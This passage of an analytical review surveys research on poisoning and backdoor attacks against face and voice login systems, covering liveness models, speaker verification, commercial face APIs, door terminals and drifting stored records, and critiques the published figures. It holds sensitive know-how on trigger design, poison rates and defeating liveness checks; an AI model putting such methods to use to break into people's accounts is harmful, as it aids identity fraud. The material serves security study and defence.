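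One column in the later version's detailed results is mislabelled as the liveness model's false rejection rate on faces without a trigger. The figure for the clean AENet model is about 96 per cent, which would mean rejecting nearly all genuine users, yet AENet classified 95.3 per cent of pictures correctly when tested alone. The first version labels the same figures as acceptance rates, which must be right. In the rows for poisoned liveness models, the figures fall to between 8 and 33 per cent because the test pictures there are spoofs, so a high value in those rows is bad, although it is good in most others.

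### Poisoned detectors

A backdoor in the face detector can cause a false match even though the detector does not compare faces. Le Roux and colleagues believe they were the first to attack face detection this way, and they tried two methods.

For the false-face attack, training pictures contained a small pasted square of random colours with a blue border, labelled as a face. The detector then learned to detect a face wherever the square appeared. At login, the later stages crop and process the square itself. If the accomplice enrolled with the same square, the extractor compares two pictures of one object. Clean extractors would be expected to match these, and they usually did so more than 95 per cent of the time.

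The results again depended on the liveness check. With the MobileNetV1 detector, the liveness model AENet accepted about 33 per cent of these false faces, while MobileNetV2 accepted less than 3 per cent. The two models accepted half-transparent squares more often, at about 58 and 28 per cent respectively, but a real card is not half transparent. A login that processes only the largest face in view might also ignore the card and process the face of the person holding it.

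For the other method, the experimenters kept the real face and moved its five marked points in the training labels. They call this a 30-degree rotation, but the formula in their appendix uses an angle of 0.3, which is about 17 degrees if it is in radians. The formula also rotates the points around the corner of the picture instead of the centre of the face. This would move a point in the middle of the picture about 135 pixels, close to the average of 141 to 146 that they measured. The false points therefore probably lie well away from the real eyes and mouth. Alignment then moves these points to the standard positions, which pushes much of the face out of the crop and fills the gap with grey.

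This would explain why misaligned faces of different people can match. The extractor was trained to tell people apart only in upright, centred faces. In badly placed crops, shared features such as the tilt and the grey area can therefore outweigh the differences between people. The effect was clearest in the clean IRSE50 extractor, which matched less than 1 per cent of ordinary pairs of different people, about 21 per cent of pairs with the wave, and about 97 per cent when the detector also misplaced the points.

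The outcome depended almost entirely on the liveness model. The misplacement attack using the wave had a survival rate between 82 and 94 per cent in all ten systems with AENet, but never more than 1.6 per cent with MobileNetV2. The published average of 36.5 per cent is too low because it comes from multiplying the average rates for the three stages. Averaging the 20 survival rates gives 45.5 per cent, but no system had a rate close to either average. An organisation therefore has to test its own combination of models to know its exposure.

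MobileNetV2 was stricter, but it also rejected about 15 per cent of ordinary live faces, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for AENet.

In front of a real camera, the false-face trigger reliably activated the detector's backdoor. The misplacement attack was less reliable, and the marked points flickered between their true and false positions.

### The sticky-note test

The most realistic test of a poisoned extractor used a beige sticky note. Le Roux and colleagues photographed a hand-held note 20 times at different angles and in different light. They cut the notes out of the photos, pasted them onto training faces with random transformations, and used false labels to plant an all-to-one backdoor in MobileFaceNet. The poisoned model was about as accurate on normal faces as comparable models.

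They then built a complete system with MobileNetV1 and AENet and photographed ten people with a webcam nine times over two days. The earlier survival rates of up to 70 per cent within a day and about 20 per cent across days come from just over 50 pairs of different people. The team attributes the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

The lower figure better reflects real logins, because people usually enrol on one day and log in on another. Both figures are rough estimates. With 50 pairs, chance could move a rate of 70 per cent by about 13 points either way, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same ten people appear in many pairs. As with the pasted glasses, testing the note on a clean extractor would help to separate the backdoor's effect from the note's own.

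The same-day result shows that a liveness model can pass faces with a real object much more often than faces with a pasted one. Because 70 per cent of attempts got through, AENet must have passed at least 70 per cent of the faces with the note, compared with 20.5 per cent of those with the pasted patch. Real paper has natural edges and shadows, which a square of random pixels lacks. Tests with pasted triggers may therefore overstate how well a liveness check protects against ordinary objects.

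The note also failed in several ways:

- A hand covered two or more of its sides.
- Someone crossed it out, drew over two or more sides, or drew a large circle on it.
- Someone squeezed it, so that the light fell unevenly on its surface.

Neither small dots nor red writing on the note made the trigger less effective. The writing probably had no effect because one of the 20 notes used in training had the word "test" on it. The model seems to have learned to respond to a plain, evenly lit shape with most of its outline visible. An attacker would need to hold the note carefully, and a guard at a staffed entrance would probably question this.

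### An impossible result with a quality filter

Some systems also grade face pictures for quality and reject poor ones. In a preliminary test, Le Roux and colleagues added a ready-made quality filter between the detector and the liveness model. The table compares the system with and without the filter. All figures are percentages, and those marked "about" were calculated from other published figures.

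| Trigger | Passed the filter | Passed liveness, no filter | Passed liveness, with filter | Survival, no filter | Survival, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 90.3 | 20.5 | 59.4 | about 20 | 51.3 |
| Mask | 79.1 | about 20 | 59.7 | about 20 | 45.1 |
| Wave | 70.2 | 79.4 | 90.4 | about 71 | 29.8 |

On these figures, adding the filter more than doubled the survival rate of the patch and the mask. That cannot happen if the pictures and the other stages stay the same, because a filter can only remove faces. Without the filter, 20.5 per cent of the detected faces with the patch passed the liveness check. With it, 90.3 per cent passed the filter and 59.4 per cent of those passed the liveness check, so 53.6 per cent passed both. Even if the filter had removed only faces that the liveness model would have rejected, at most 22.7 per cent of the remaining faces would have passed the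 liveness check.

The detection results are identical in the two tests, which suggests that both used the same pictures and that something changed after the detection stage. The change could be in the liveness model or in how the software crops and resizes the face between stages. The team does not explain the difference. The filter's own pass rates may still be valid, and they suggest that it gives little protection against a small patch. But the test is not evidence that a quality filter helps an attacker. The wave's lower survival rate is just as doubtful, because it depends on the same unexplained change.

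### Backdoors in the liveness model

The survival rate does not cover attacks that combine a poisoned liveness model with ordinary spoofing, in which the attacker holds up a photograph of the victim with the trigger added. The attacker needs no accomplice, because a clean extractor can match the photograph to the victim's record if the trigger leaves enough of the face visible.

Le Roux and colleagues planted such backdoors by poisoning a tenth of the training data: they added triggers to spoof pictures and changed the labels from "spoof" to "live". On ready-cropped pictures, every trigger worked at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The next table shows the percentage of spoofs that the same models accepted in complete systems with the MobileNetV1 detector. Each cell gives the figure with the trigger, then without it.

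| Trigger | AENet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wave | 98 / 14 | 94 / 12 |
| Glasses | 87 / 21 | 67 / 32 |
| Random patch | 43 / 19 | 73 / 15 |
| Computed patch | 7 / 8 | 22 / 17 |

Glasses are again the most worrying of the triggers that someone could easily add to a photograph. On AENet, they quadrupled the share of spoofs accepted, while accuracy on ready-cropped pictures fell only from 95.3 per cent for the clean model to 95.0. On MobileNetV2, the glasses backdoor cut accuracy from 94.6 to 84.3 per cent, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

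This method leaves plainly mislabelled pictures in the training data, such as a printed face marked as live. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes an attack designed to avoid that. The attacker chooses one spoof picture as the trigger, such as a certain person's face on a phone screen. A neural network then alters live training pictures so that they look almost unchanged to a person but contain features of the spoof that a face-recognition model can detect. The altered pictures keep their correct label, "live". A liveness model trained on them can learn to accept the chosen spoof as live too.

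The hiding technique comes from privacy research, where it disguises whose face is in a photograph. Its network is trained to keep each altered picture looking close to the original while moving its facial features away from the original's and towards those of the other picture. Iwamatsu and colleagues saw only tiny differences around the eyes and mouth, while two other techniques they tried left visible stripes.

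They tested the attack on two public video collections, one of 165 people and one of 55, and always took the trigger from the collection they were not using for training. They attacked STDN, which separates the traces of a spoof from the face, and PatchNet, which checks small pieces of the picture for signs of particular screens and cameras. The error in the table is the average of the rate of accepting spoofs and the rate of rejecting live faces.

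| Model and test | Pictures replaced | Error before and after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, trained on prints and tested on screens | 50% | 12.7%, 19.1% | 100% |
| PatchNet, new poses and expressions | 60% | 2.6%, 2.0% | 100% |
| PatchNet, new cameras | 80% | 8.4%, 8.0% | 43% |

In the STDN test, the error rose by half according to Iwamatsu and colleagues' figures, although they say it barely changed. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because the separate pre-attack errors they report for their comparison with another hiding technique differ from those in the table by only about one percentage point. The PatchNet result with new poses and expressions is better evidence for a hidden backdoor, because the error did not rise there.

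The STDN test also favoured the attacker because the model had trained only on printed spoofs, while the trigger was a face on a screen. Its training data therefore had no examples of screen spoofs to directly contradict the poison. When STDN trained on both kinds of spoof, the attack could not raise its success rate without also raising the error.

The biggest practical obstacle is the amount of data the attacker must poison. Every successful test replaced at least half of the pictures, probably counting only the live ones, since the attack leaves the spoofs alone. Replacing that many still requires control over the dataset.

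The chosen spoof must also pass the rest of the login. Iwamatsu and colleagues fed pictures from an existing collection to the liveness model, so they did not test whether the attack still works when someone holds a screen up to a different camera in different light. A clean extractor will match the chosen picture only to the account of the person it shows. The attacker therefore has to pick the victim and obtain the picture before the model is trained, unless the backdoor also accepts similar pictures of other people, which the researchers did not measure.

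## Tests on voice login, including over the telephone

In voice login, a physical trigger is a sound that reaches the system through the air or over a telephone line. An attacker might play it from a phone held near a smart speaker, or into the handset during a call to a bank. The loudspeaker, the room's echo, background noise and the microphone all change the sound, and a traditional telephone line carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. A trigger that works as a sound file may therefore fail when someone plays it aloud.

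A played sound also has a weakness that trigger glasses don't, because it is usually a recording and voice liveness checks are meant to detect recordings. Most of the tests below sent the sound straight to the speaker model, without a liveness check.

### Twenty tones for twenty groups of voices

Later voice studies mostly compare their results with the 2020 experiment by Zhai and colleagues, who wanted a universal attack on customers who enrol after training. Adding the same quiet tone to recordings of every speaker in the training data is the obvious method, but it gives training two conflicting goals. The model has to keep different people's embeddings apart, while the tone appears with every speaker and so doesn't help identify any of them. Either the model ignores the tone and the attack fails, or the tone draws everyone's embeddings together and the model can no longer tell people apart.

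They solved this by sorting the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and giving each group its own tone. The model can then link each tone to one region of the embedding space without merging the regions. A new customer's voice will probably fall near one of the groups, so the attacker plays all 20 tones in turn.

The table gives results for two model designs, d-vector and x-vector, with 15 per cent of the data poisoned. TIMIT contains clean recordings of 630 people. VoxCeleb contains noisy speech from YouTube, and the team used 500 of its speakers. Each cell gives the error rate on normal users (the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates), then the attack success rate, both as percentages.

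| Model and data | No poison | One tone for everybody | Twenty tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3 / 2.5 | 7.7 / 0.0 | 5.3 / 63.5 |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 47.3 |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0 / 4.0 | 21.1 / 99.5 | 13.0 / 52.0 |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3 / 0.8 | 19.7 / 2.5 | 15.7 / 45.0 |

The single tone failed in three cases and ruined the model in the fourth. The 20 tones succeeded much more often, but an attack counted as a success if any one of them passed. If exactly one tone works for each vulnerable customer and the system locks after three failures, an attacker who picks three tones at random would get in about 10 per cent of the time in the best case, not 63.5 per cent. Using more groups raised the success rate and changed the error rate little, but it also requires more attempts.

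Zhai and colleagues fed the tones to the model as files and did not play them aloud. The method may also depend on a small training set. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, report that the method did not work on VoxCeleb2, whose training set has 5,994 speakers.

### One voice in the middle of the crowd

*MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the series of tones with a single three-second clip of a synthetic voice speaking an ordinary sentence. The clip's embedding is as close as possible to the average of many people's voice embeddings.

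A simplified calculation shows why a voice in the middle can match so many others. Suppose all voices share a common component and otherwise differ at random. If two strangers have an average similarity of s, a point in the shared direction has a similarity of √s with each of them. For example, if s is 0.36, this central point scores 0.6 against everybody. At a threshold of 0.50, strangers would not match one another, but the central point would match them all. If embeddings were spread evenly in every direction, as in the earlier calculation for faces, s would be zero and there would be no such point.

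The poisoning strengthens this effect. The attacker adds the synthetic voice to the training data under every speaker's name, so training pulls each speaker's embeddings towards it. The synthetic voice conflicts less than a tone does with the goal of keeping speakers apart, because it starts out in the middle. The attack also works on people who were not in the training data, because a new voice usually resembles somebody in a large collection. On an unpoisoned model, Guo and colleagues found that a newcomer's closest match had an average similarity of about 0.5 among 100 speakers and more than 0.7 among 900.

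*MASTERKEY* says that the earlier method, by Zhai and colleagues, needs 40 tones of six seconds each, or 240 seconds in all. But Zhai and colleagues' main experiment used 20 tones, which would take 120 seconds, and *MASTERKEY*'s own comparison table also gives 20. The table is a weak basis for ranking the two methods because its results for the earlier attack on the LibriSpeech collection, an error rate of 13.0 per cent and a success rate of 52.0 per cent, are identical to those Zhai and colleagues published for a different collection, VoxCeleb.

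The team started with six ready-made models, made 53 poisoned versions, and tested each on 310 people who were not in the training data. The next table gives the results, as percentages, at a poison rate of 15 per cent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a training loss based on comparing recordings with each speaker's average, and the second is for one based on naming the speaker.

| Model | Success, no poison | Success, poisoned | Error, no poison | Error, poisoned |
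|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0 | 100, 100 | 4.8 | 5.7, 10.6 |
| Vgg-M | 52.2 | 87.5, 100 | 9.4 | 8.5, 11.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7 | 78.3, 75.5 | 6.4 | 8.7, 9.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 0 | 72.4, 74.1 | 7.8 | 6.8, 9.1 |
| AERT | 0 | 77.8, 72.1 | 11.3 | 7.5, 16.6 |
| ECAPA | 64.1 | 79.6, 70.7 | 5.6 | 9.6, 12.4 |

The paper's headline figure of 100 per cent applies to only two of the six models, and for one of those, only with one loss function. On Vgg-M and ECAPA, the synthetic voice already matched more than half the people before poisoning. Poisoning ECAPA added between 7 and 16 percentage points to the success rate and roughly doubled the error rate.

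The other headline figure is about 50 per cent success at a poison rate of 3 per cent, but results again varied widely between models. Guo and colleagues tested four models at different poison rates. The attack on D-Vector stopped working below 9 per cent. Vgg-M accepted the sound at least 43 per cent of the time at every rate down to 1 per cent, but this is no evidence of a backdoor, because the clean version accepted it 52 per cent of the time. The best evidence at low rates comes from ResNet-50 and AERT, which rarely or never accepted the sound when clean but accepted it about 40 per cent of the time with 1 per cent poisoning.

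These rates also assume that the attacker can poison recordings from every speaker. The attack on D-Vector failed when fewer than three-quarters of the speakers had poisoned recordings, though the other models were less sensitive to this proportion. An attacker could meet this condition by publishing a whole dataset, but not by contributing a few recordings to someone else's.

Models poisoned with one sentence also responded to other sentences in the same synthetic voice, with a median similarity of about 0.8. The trigger is therefore the voice more than any particular recording. This would help an attacker if a login asked for a set phrase.

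### A threshold that may let everybody in

For every model, Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the similarity exceeded 0.75. But they measured error rates for normal users at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, which differs from model to model. A model's attack success rate and error rate may therefore describe login systems with different thresholds.

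One experiment suggests that a threshold of 0.75 was much too lenient. It used a model poisoned with data from 100 to 500 speakers and then enrolled 921 other people.

| Speakers in the poisoned data | People matched, of 921 | Average similarity to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 245 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 862 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 921 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 921 | 0.92 |

The square-root argument also works in reverse. If one sound has an average similarity of m with a large group of people, those people's average similarity with one another must be at least about m². In the last row, m is 0.92, so the stored records of two different people had an average similarity of at least about 0.85, above the 0.75 needed for a match. A single login recording varies more than a stored average of three recordings, so ordinary impostors would score somewhat lower, but many would probably still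 pass.

No operator could use such a system at that threshold. The central voice might also pass at a stricter one, because it is closer to everyone than they are to each other, but the result of 921 out of 921 does not show that it would. The same doubt applies to the 100 per cent for D-Vector, where the median similarity to the trigger was close to 1.

### When the attacker controls training

Universal attacks on voice succeed even more often if the attacker also trains the model. *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses a set of recordings of the attacker's own voice as the trigger. An extra term in the loss trains the model to match those recordings with everyone else's. With fixed recordings, the attack succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time on TIMIT and 87.4 per cent on VoxCeleb. The error rate on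 normal users rose from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent on TIMIT and from 12.0 to 14.4 per cent on VoxCeleb.

Success again meant that at least one of several recordings passed. Another version was meant to accept anything the attacker says, which would let the attacker pass a liveness check by speaking live. Its success rates were 91.0 and 74.8 per cent, but the test reused the training recordings, so it is not known whether new speech would work.

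Most of the attack's success came from the extra loss term. When Zhao and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and only swapped the attacker's recordings into other speakers' data, the success rate fell to between 10 and 36 per cent. This version is much closer to what a data supplier could do.

### Clicks, and voices that happen to be alike

Fortier and colleagues asked whether one poisoned model could hold many separate backdoors. As triggers, they used 220-millisecond clicks from everyday objects such as pens and computer mice, each placed at a random point in the speech. False labels tied each click to a different person. The clicks were about as loud as the speech, so they were audible but could pass for background noise.

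On a fixed list of 5,994 people, a single click succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time with 0.85 per cent of the data poisoned. With 50 clicks for 50 people and 16.6 per cent of the data poisoned, the average success rate was 69 per cent and the lowest was 54 per cent. The widely quoted figure of 95.04 per cent is for the most successful click. Normal accuracy fell only from 92.2 to 91.1 per cent.

They also tried using the same click for 20 different people. The model gave the intended name 5 per cent of the time and one of the other 19 names almost all the rest of the time. It had learned the click well, but nothing in the click distinguished the person the attacker meant from the other 19. Like the result with a single tone for all speakers, this suggests that putting one trigger under many names in the training data is not enough to make it open many accounts.

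To choose victims for the open-set login test, the team matched each target in the training data with the most similar-sounding of 1,211 newly enrolled people. They then measured whether a stranger's speech with the click passed as the victim's.

| How they chose the pairs | Similarity of the two voices | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Targets fixed first, then the closest victim | 0.33 to 0.73 | mostly below 20% |
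| The 20 most similar pairs overall | 0.75 to 0.98 | above 90% for several pairs, but some failed |

For most enrolled people, the closest match in the training data had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70, so the second row is a best case for the attacker. Two voices with a similarity of 0.98 may even belong to one person who appears in the two collections under different names. The tests also used the threshold that balances the two kinds of error, which is more lenient than a bank would normally choose. To get into a particular customer's account, an attacker would have to know what that customer sounds like and find a very similar voice in the training data.

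### From a loudspeaker

Guo and colleagues played their synthetic voice from a loudspeaker and recorded it on an iPhone 12 at distances from 0.2 to 1 metre. They gave the recordings to four poisoned models, and most of the success rates were above 80 per cent, with no clear decline as the distance increased. Although the victims were 310 different enrolled people, the test used the same loudspeaker and phone throughout, so it was smaller than it looks.

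Other loudspeaker tests used fixed lists of people. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, found that short single-frequency tones and ultrasound became much less effective when played in a real room, because echo and noise distorted them and many speech models discard high frequencies. So they made the echo the trigger. Every room adds a pattern of reflections to a voice, and that pattern depends largely on the room's size and wall materials. The attacker poisons the training data with speech that has a simulated version of one room's echo, and later talks in that room. To keep ordinary users from setting off the backdoor, the poisoning ties it to one speaker who is not on the list. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 97 to 100 per cent of the time on three models, tested in five rooms. The team played recorded speech from a loudspeaker to stand in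 for the attacker's voice, but the attack is designed to need no device.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, got better results with a tone. They played a tone, an everyday sound and a room echo to three phones in a meeting room, and every attempt on the speaker models succeeded. Each trigger had only ten recordings per phone, so the true failure rate for each trigger on each phone could still be as high as one in four. They poisoned 20 per cent of the training data and added the triggers before the training software applied its usual random distortions. The model may therefore have learned to recognise the tone in distorted form, which would explain why the tone still worked when played in the room.

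Xin, Lyu and Ma (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used everyday sounds as triggers on models that transcribe speech or recognise commands, and reached nearly 100 per cent success at a 5 per cent poison rate. They point out that the same sound also activates the backdoor when it occurs naturally. In a login system, this would let in people who know nothing of the attack, which could expose it.

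In the newest of these tests, *GDBACK* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues created the trigger by filtering the speech itself instead of adding a separate sound. The filter delays a narrow band of frequencies by a few milliseconds without changing their loudness, and the speech still sounds nearly normal. The team poisoned 5 per cent of the data for models that recognise 251 people, then played 200 filtered recordings from a smartphone to a computer a metre away.

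| Model | Success as a file | Success through the air |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 100% | 96.5% |
| x-vector | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| RawNet3 | 96.0% | 78.0% |

The backdoor is selective, since moving the delayed band by 500 hertz cut the attack's success on one model from 98.7 per cent to 1.5 per cent or less. But the team did not report how well the models recognised unfiltered speech played the same way. In a simulation of a room with a fairly long echo, normal accuracy on ECAPA-TDNN dropped from 98.9 to 40.2 per cent, while the attack still succeeded 82.0 per cent of the time. A model that fails so often for normal users would not be in service in such a room, even though the trigger still works.

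An inaudible sound can also act as the trigger. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* reports attack success rates above 98.2 per cent with audio files and 81.0 per cent in physical tests on models that recognise wake words and speakers.

### Down a telephone line

To test voice login over the telephone, Guo and colleagues made a call, played the synthetic voice into the caller's phone and captured the sound from the phone at the other end. They used the receiving phone in place of a server connected to the telephone network, which they didn't have.

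To prepare for the call, they poisoned the models with a degraded version of the sound. They roughly imitated a phone line by adding noise, removing everything outside 300 to 3,400 hertz and making the samples coarser. Without this step, the attack worked notably worse over the telephone. They report an 80 per cent success rate on all six models with this step, but they also give an average of "over 60%". The lower figure may include calls without the preparation. Both figures depend on the threshold of 0.75.

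| Route to the model | Models | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct input | six | 71 to 100% |
| Loudspeaker, up to 1 metre | four | mostly above 80% |
| Telephone call | six | 80%, or over 60% on average |

A telephone line also affects how well a system recognises honest callers, which makes the result hard to apply to a bank. Xiong and colleagues removed everything above 3,400 hertz from their test recordings rather than making real calls. Normal accuracy fell from 98.9 to 13.6 per cent on ECAPA-TDNN and from 99.6 to 13.4 per cent on x-vector. Models trained on full-range recordings can be useless on the telephone, so a telephone login would need a model trained on telephone speech, and none of these experiments involved poisoning one.

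The attack by Xiong and colleagues still succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time after the same cut. This may mean little for the two models that had stopped working, because they might also have identified speech without the trigger as the target's. RawNet3 is better evidence because it still had a normal accuracy of 94.1 per cent, and the attack succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. The trigger is centred on 4,000 hertz, outside the telephone band, but it also affects frequencies inside the band. The formula for their filter gives a delay of about 12 milliseconds at the centre and about 2 milliseconds at 3,400 hertz.

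Limiting sound to the telephone band weakens some voice backdoors more than others. *You Are the Trigger* describes a transcription model with a backdoor triggered by the voice of the actor Judi Dench. The telephone band reduced its activation rate to 53.2 per cent, with a spread of 49 points across three training runs, which means the backdoor worked almost every time in some runs and hardly at all in others. An attacker who could not test the finished model would not know which of these results the developer's training had produced.

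### Are voices easier to attack than faces?

Universal attacks look much stronger for voice than for face in the published figures. The next table compares the voice results with the two main face studies from the section on systems that enrol new users.

| Universal attack | Attacker controls | Poison rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, Le Roux and colleagues | data, and in one version the loss | 5% for the data-only version | at most 15% |
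| Voice, Zhai and colleagues | data | 15% | 45 to 64%, with 20 tries |
| Voice, Guo, Chen and colleagues | data | 15% | 71 to 100% |
| Face, Guo, Tondi and Barni | data and training | 1% | over 90% |
| Voice, Zhao and colleagues | data and training | 1 to 25% | 87 to 92% |

Faces and voices give similar results when the attacker designs the training to make one identity match everyone. They differ only in attacks through the data, where the voice studies used three times the poison rate and very different models. Le Roux and colleagues trained face models on about 85,000 people, with losses that force a margin between different people's embeddings. The first two voice studies in the table used hundreds of speakers, and Zhai and colleagues' loss sets no such margin. A model trained less extensively to tell people apart probably leaves their embeddings closer together, which makes a central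 trigger easier to place.

The voice study with the most training speakers fits this explanation. Fortier and colleagues could not get the grouping method to work on a model trained with nearly 6,000 people, and their clicks mostly failed unless the victim sounded very similar to someone in the training data. The apparent weakness of voice login may come more from small training sets and lenient thresholds than from voices themselves. Testing this would require running the same attack on face and voice models trained on similar numbers of people, with thresholds set to the same false acceptance rate.

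## Tests on commercial products and stored face records

Outside researchers can rarely get permission to poison a vendor's training data, so those who want to test a finished product instead attack the record that the system stores for each user. The attack leaves the extractor unchanged but makes the record match the wrong people.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *UniID*, call direct access to training data unrealistic for commercial systems, and other researchers who test products agree. This assumption is reasonable for an outsider facing a finished product but less reasonable for a supplier, since face systems commonly rely on outsourced data and training, as Le Roux and colleagues point out.

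### An accomplice who enrols in a printed pattern

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024), by Jiahao Chen, Zhiqiang Shen and colleagues, reports the broadest product test. This is a different team from the one that tested the purple sunglasses. The test used the original version of the computed mask that Le Roux and colleagues tried in complete systems. An accomplice enrols while wearing a printed pattern over the facial features that extractors rely on most, and other people later log in as the accomplice by wearing a copy.

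Chen, Shen and colleagues first pasted patterns onto photographs and tried them on six research extractors. Every attempt succeeded on the one extractor they had full access to. On the other five, the success rate was 92 to almost 100 per cent in the most favourable set-up and as low as 52 per cent in others. Lenient thresholds do not explain these results, because the team required a similarity of 0.35, above the models' own thresholds of 0.22 to 0.33, and at most 1.5 per cent of different people matched without the pattern.

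They then tested five commercial interfaces that let other companies add a vendor's face recognition to their own products. The first test used 500 edited photographs. In the second, five volunteers acted as accomplices and five others as intruders wearing printed patterns, which made 25 pairs. The accomplice's enrolment picture was either an edited photograph or a real one of the accomplice wearing the printed pattern.

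| Interface | Edited photographs only | Printed pattern at login, edited enrolment picture | Printed pattern at both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| All five | 72% | 72 of 125 | 72 of 125 |

On these interfaces, the attack reached 100 per cent success only with edited photographs and against only two vendors. With a printed pattern, it succeeded 58 per cent of the time overall, with results ranging from 8 to 96 per cent. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest that Huawei and Tencent may use some form of detection or a more robust model. The results may be out of date, since the Alibaba version number, 20191230, looks like a date in 2019. The team reported its findings to the affected vendors.

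The interface tests had no control with an ordinary sticker of the same size. In an earlier experiment, the same team found that covering the eyes or nose of two different people with the same mask made their embeddings much more similar. Some of the successes may therefore come from hiding part of the face rather than from the particular pattern. In either case, the vendor's remedy is to refuse to enrol partly covered faces.

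### Door terminals with a liveness check

Chen, Shen and colleagues also tested three door-access face terminals, all with liveness checks. On each terminal, they enrolled five accomplices, each with a different pattern. Five other volunteers then tried to log in using these patterns and could adjust a pattern's position up to three times. An attempt counted as a success only if the terminal identified the volunteer as the accomplice with the same pattern.

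| Terminal | Pattern alone | Pattern and a face mask |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Second | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Third | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The published success rate for the first terminal is 42 per cent, but 13 of 25 is 52 per cent, and no whole number of successes out of 25 gives 42 per cent. The paper's main text and appendix also differ on which manufacturer made which terminal, so these results can't be reliably attributed to a brand.

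The terminals were designed to recognise people in face masks. According to the team, a mask hides most of what is left of the intruder's own face, leaving the terminal little except the pattern to match. The team did not report a test with a face mask and no pattern. The scoring rule partly makes up for this. A terminal that confused all masked people would have picked the right accomplice only about one time in five, so the pattern must have determined which record matched. The team advises vendors to ask users to remove face masks before login.

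These results also confirm on real products that a liveness check can pass a live person with a printed object on the face, as the sticky-note test suggested. The samples are small, however. Even 25 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 12 per cent, and the same ten people appear in all the pairs.

### Light, angle and camera

Chen, Shen and colleagues used software to change the brightness of photographs and to tilt the faces by up to 20 degrees to either side. The attack's success rate stayed above 95 per cent in the brightness test and above 85 per cent in the tilt test. Both tests used ArcSoft, where the attack worked best. Editing a finished photograph also cannot reproduce glare on paper or restore detail lost to overexposure.

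Wu and colleagues changed the actual lighting and found that it had a much larger effect. Their attack differs in that only the accomplice wears a pattern, and only at enrolment. The pattern moves the stored record to a point between the accomplice's face and those of chosen partners, who later log in with bare faces. The accomplice can still log in normally.

In a test with 20 volunteers on Face++ and ArcSoft, the attack succeeded 86 to 87 per cent of the time with one partner. The success rate was 41 to 47 per cent with two partners, both of whom had to match, and at most 2 per cent with three or more. Universal face triggers are limited in the same way.

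The attack's success rate stayed above 80 per cent in light of 200 to 400 lux, which covers typical indoor lighting, but dropped to nearly 10 per cent at 600 lux. It might mostly fail at an outdoor gate, because even an overcast day often exceeds 1,000 lux. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that outdoor light is generally below 600 lux except in direct sun. The success rate was also above 80 per cent with three brands of camera and at every resolution tested.

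All these attacks work only if nobody objects to a strange patch on the face during enrolment. Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 users, and 85 per cent said nobody had supervised their enrolment. The sample is small, and it covers face systems in general, so enrolment at a bank may well be stricter.

### A record that drifts towards an intruder

Some systems keep changing the record after enrolment. People age, grow beards and buy new glasses, so the system adds pictures from successful logins to the stored ones. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, showed how an intruder could exploit this without an accomplice. The intruder needs a photograph of the victim and repeated access to the victim's device. The attack works in four steps:

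1. The intruder puts on coloured glasses that make his face resemble the victim's just enough to pass.
2. The system accepts the login and adds the new picture to the victim's record.
3. The record now lies slightly closer to the intruder's own face, so the next pair of glasses can disguise him a little less.
4. After enough logins, the system accepts the intruder without any glasses.

In a simplified example with invented figures, all the faces lie on a line. Anna's ten enrolment pictures are at 0 and Ben's bare face is at 1.50. The system accepts any picture within 1.00 of the average of Anna's record.

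| Ben's login | Position of his disguised face | Average of the record afterwards | Distance from Ben's bare face to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 1.50 (rejected) |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.41 (rejected) |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 1.25 (rejected) |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.39 | 1.11 (rejected) |
| 7 | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.99 (accepted) |

Anna is 0.51 from the new average, so she can still log in and has no reason to suspect anything. With a limit of 0.75 instead of 1.00, Ben would need 19 logins, and by then the system would reject Anna.

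Other systems compare a new picture with the nearest stored picture, not the average. Ben's first disguised login adds a picture at 1.00 to his stored record. His bare face is only 0.50 from that picture, so he gets in without a disguise on his next try.

Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on three research extractors with 1,000 intruder-victim pairs. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted at least half of the intruder's pictures without glasses. The table gives the range of results across the three extractors when the intruder knew the model.

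| How the system compares faces | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the record | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average, with recent pictures counting more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
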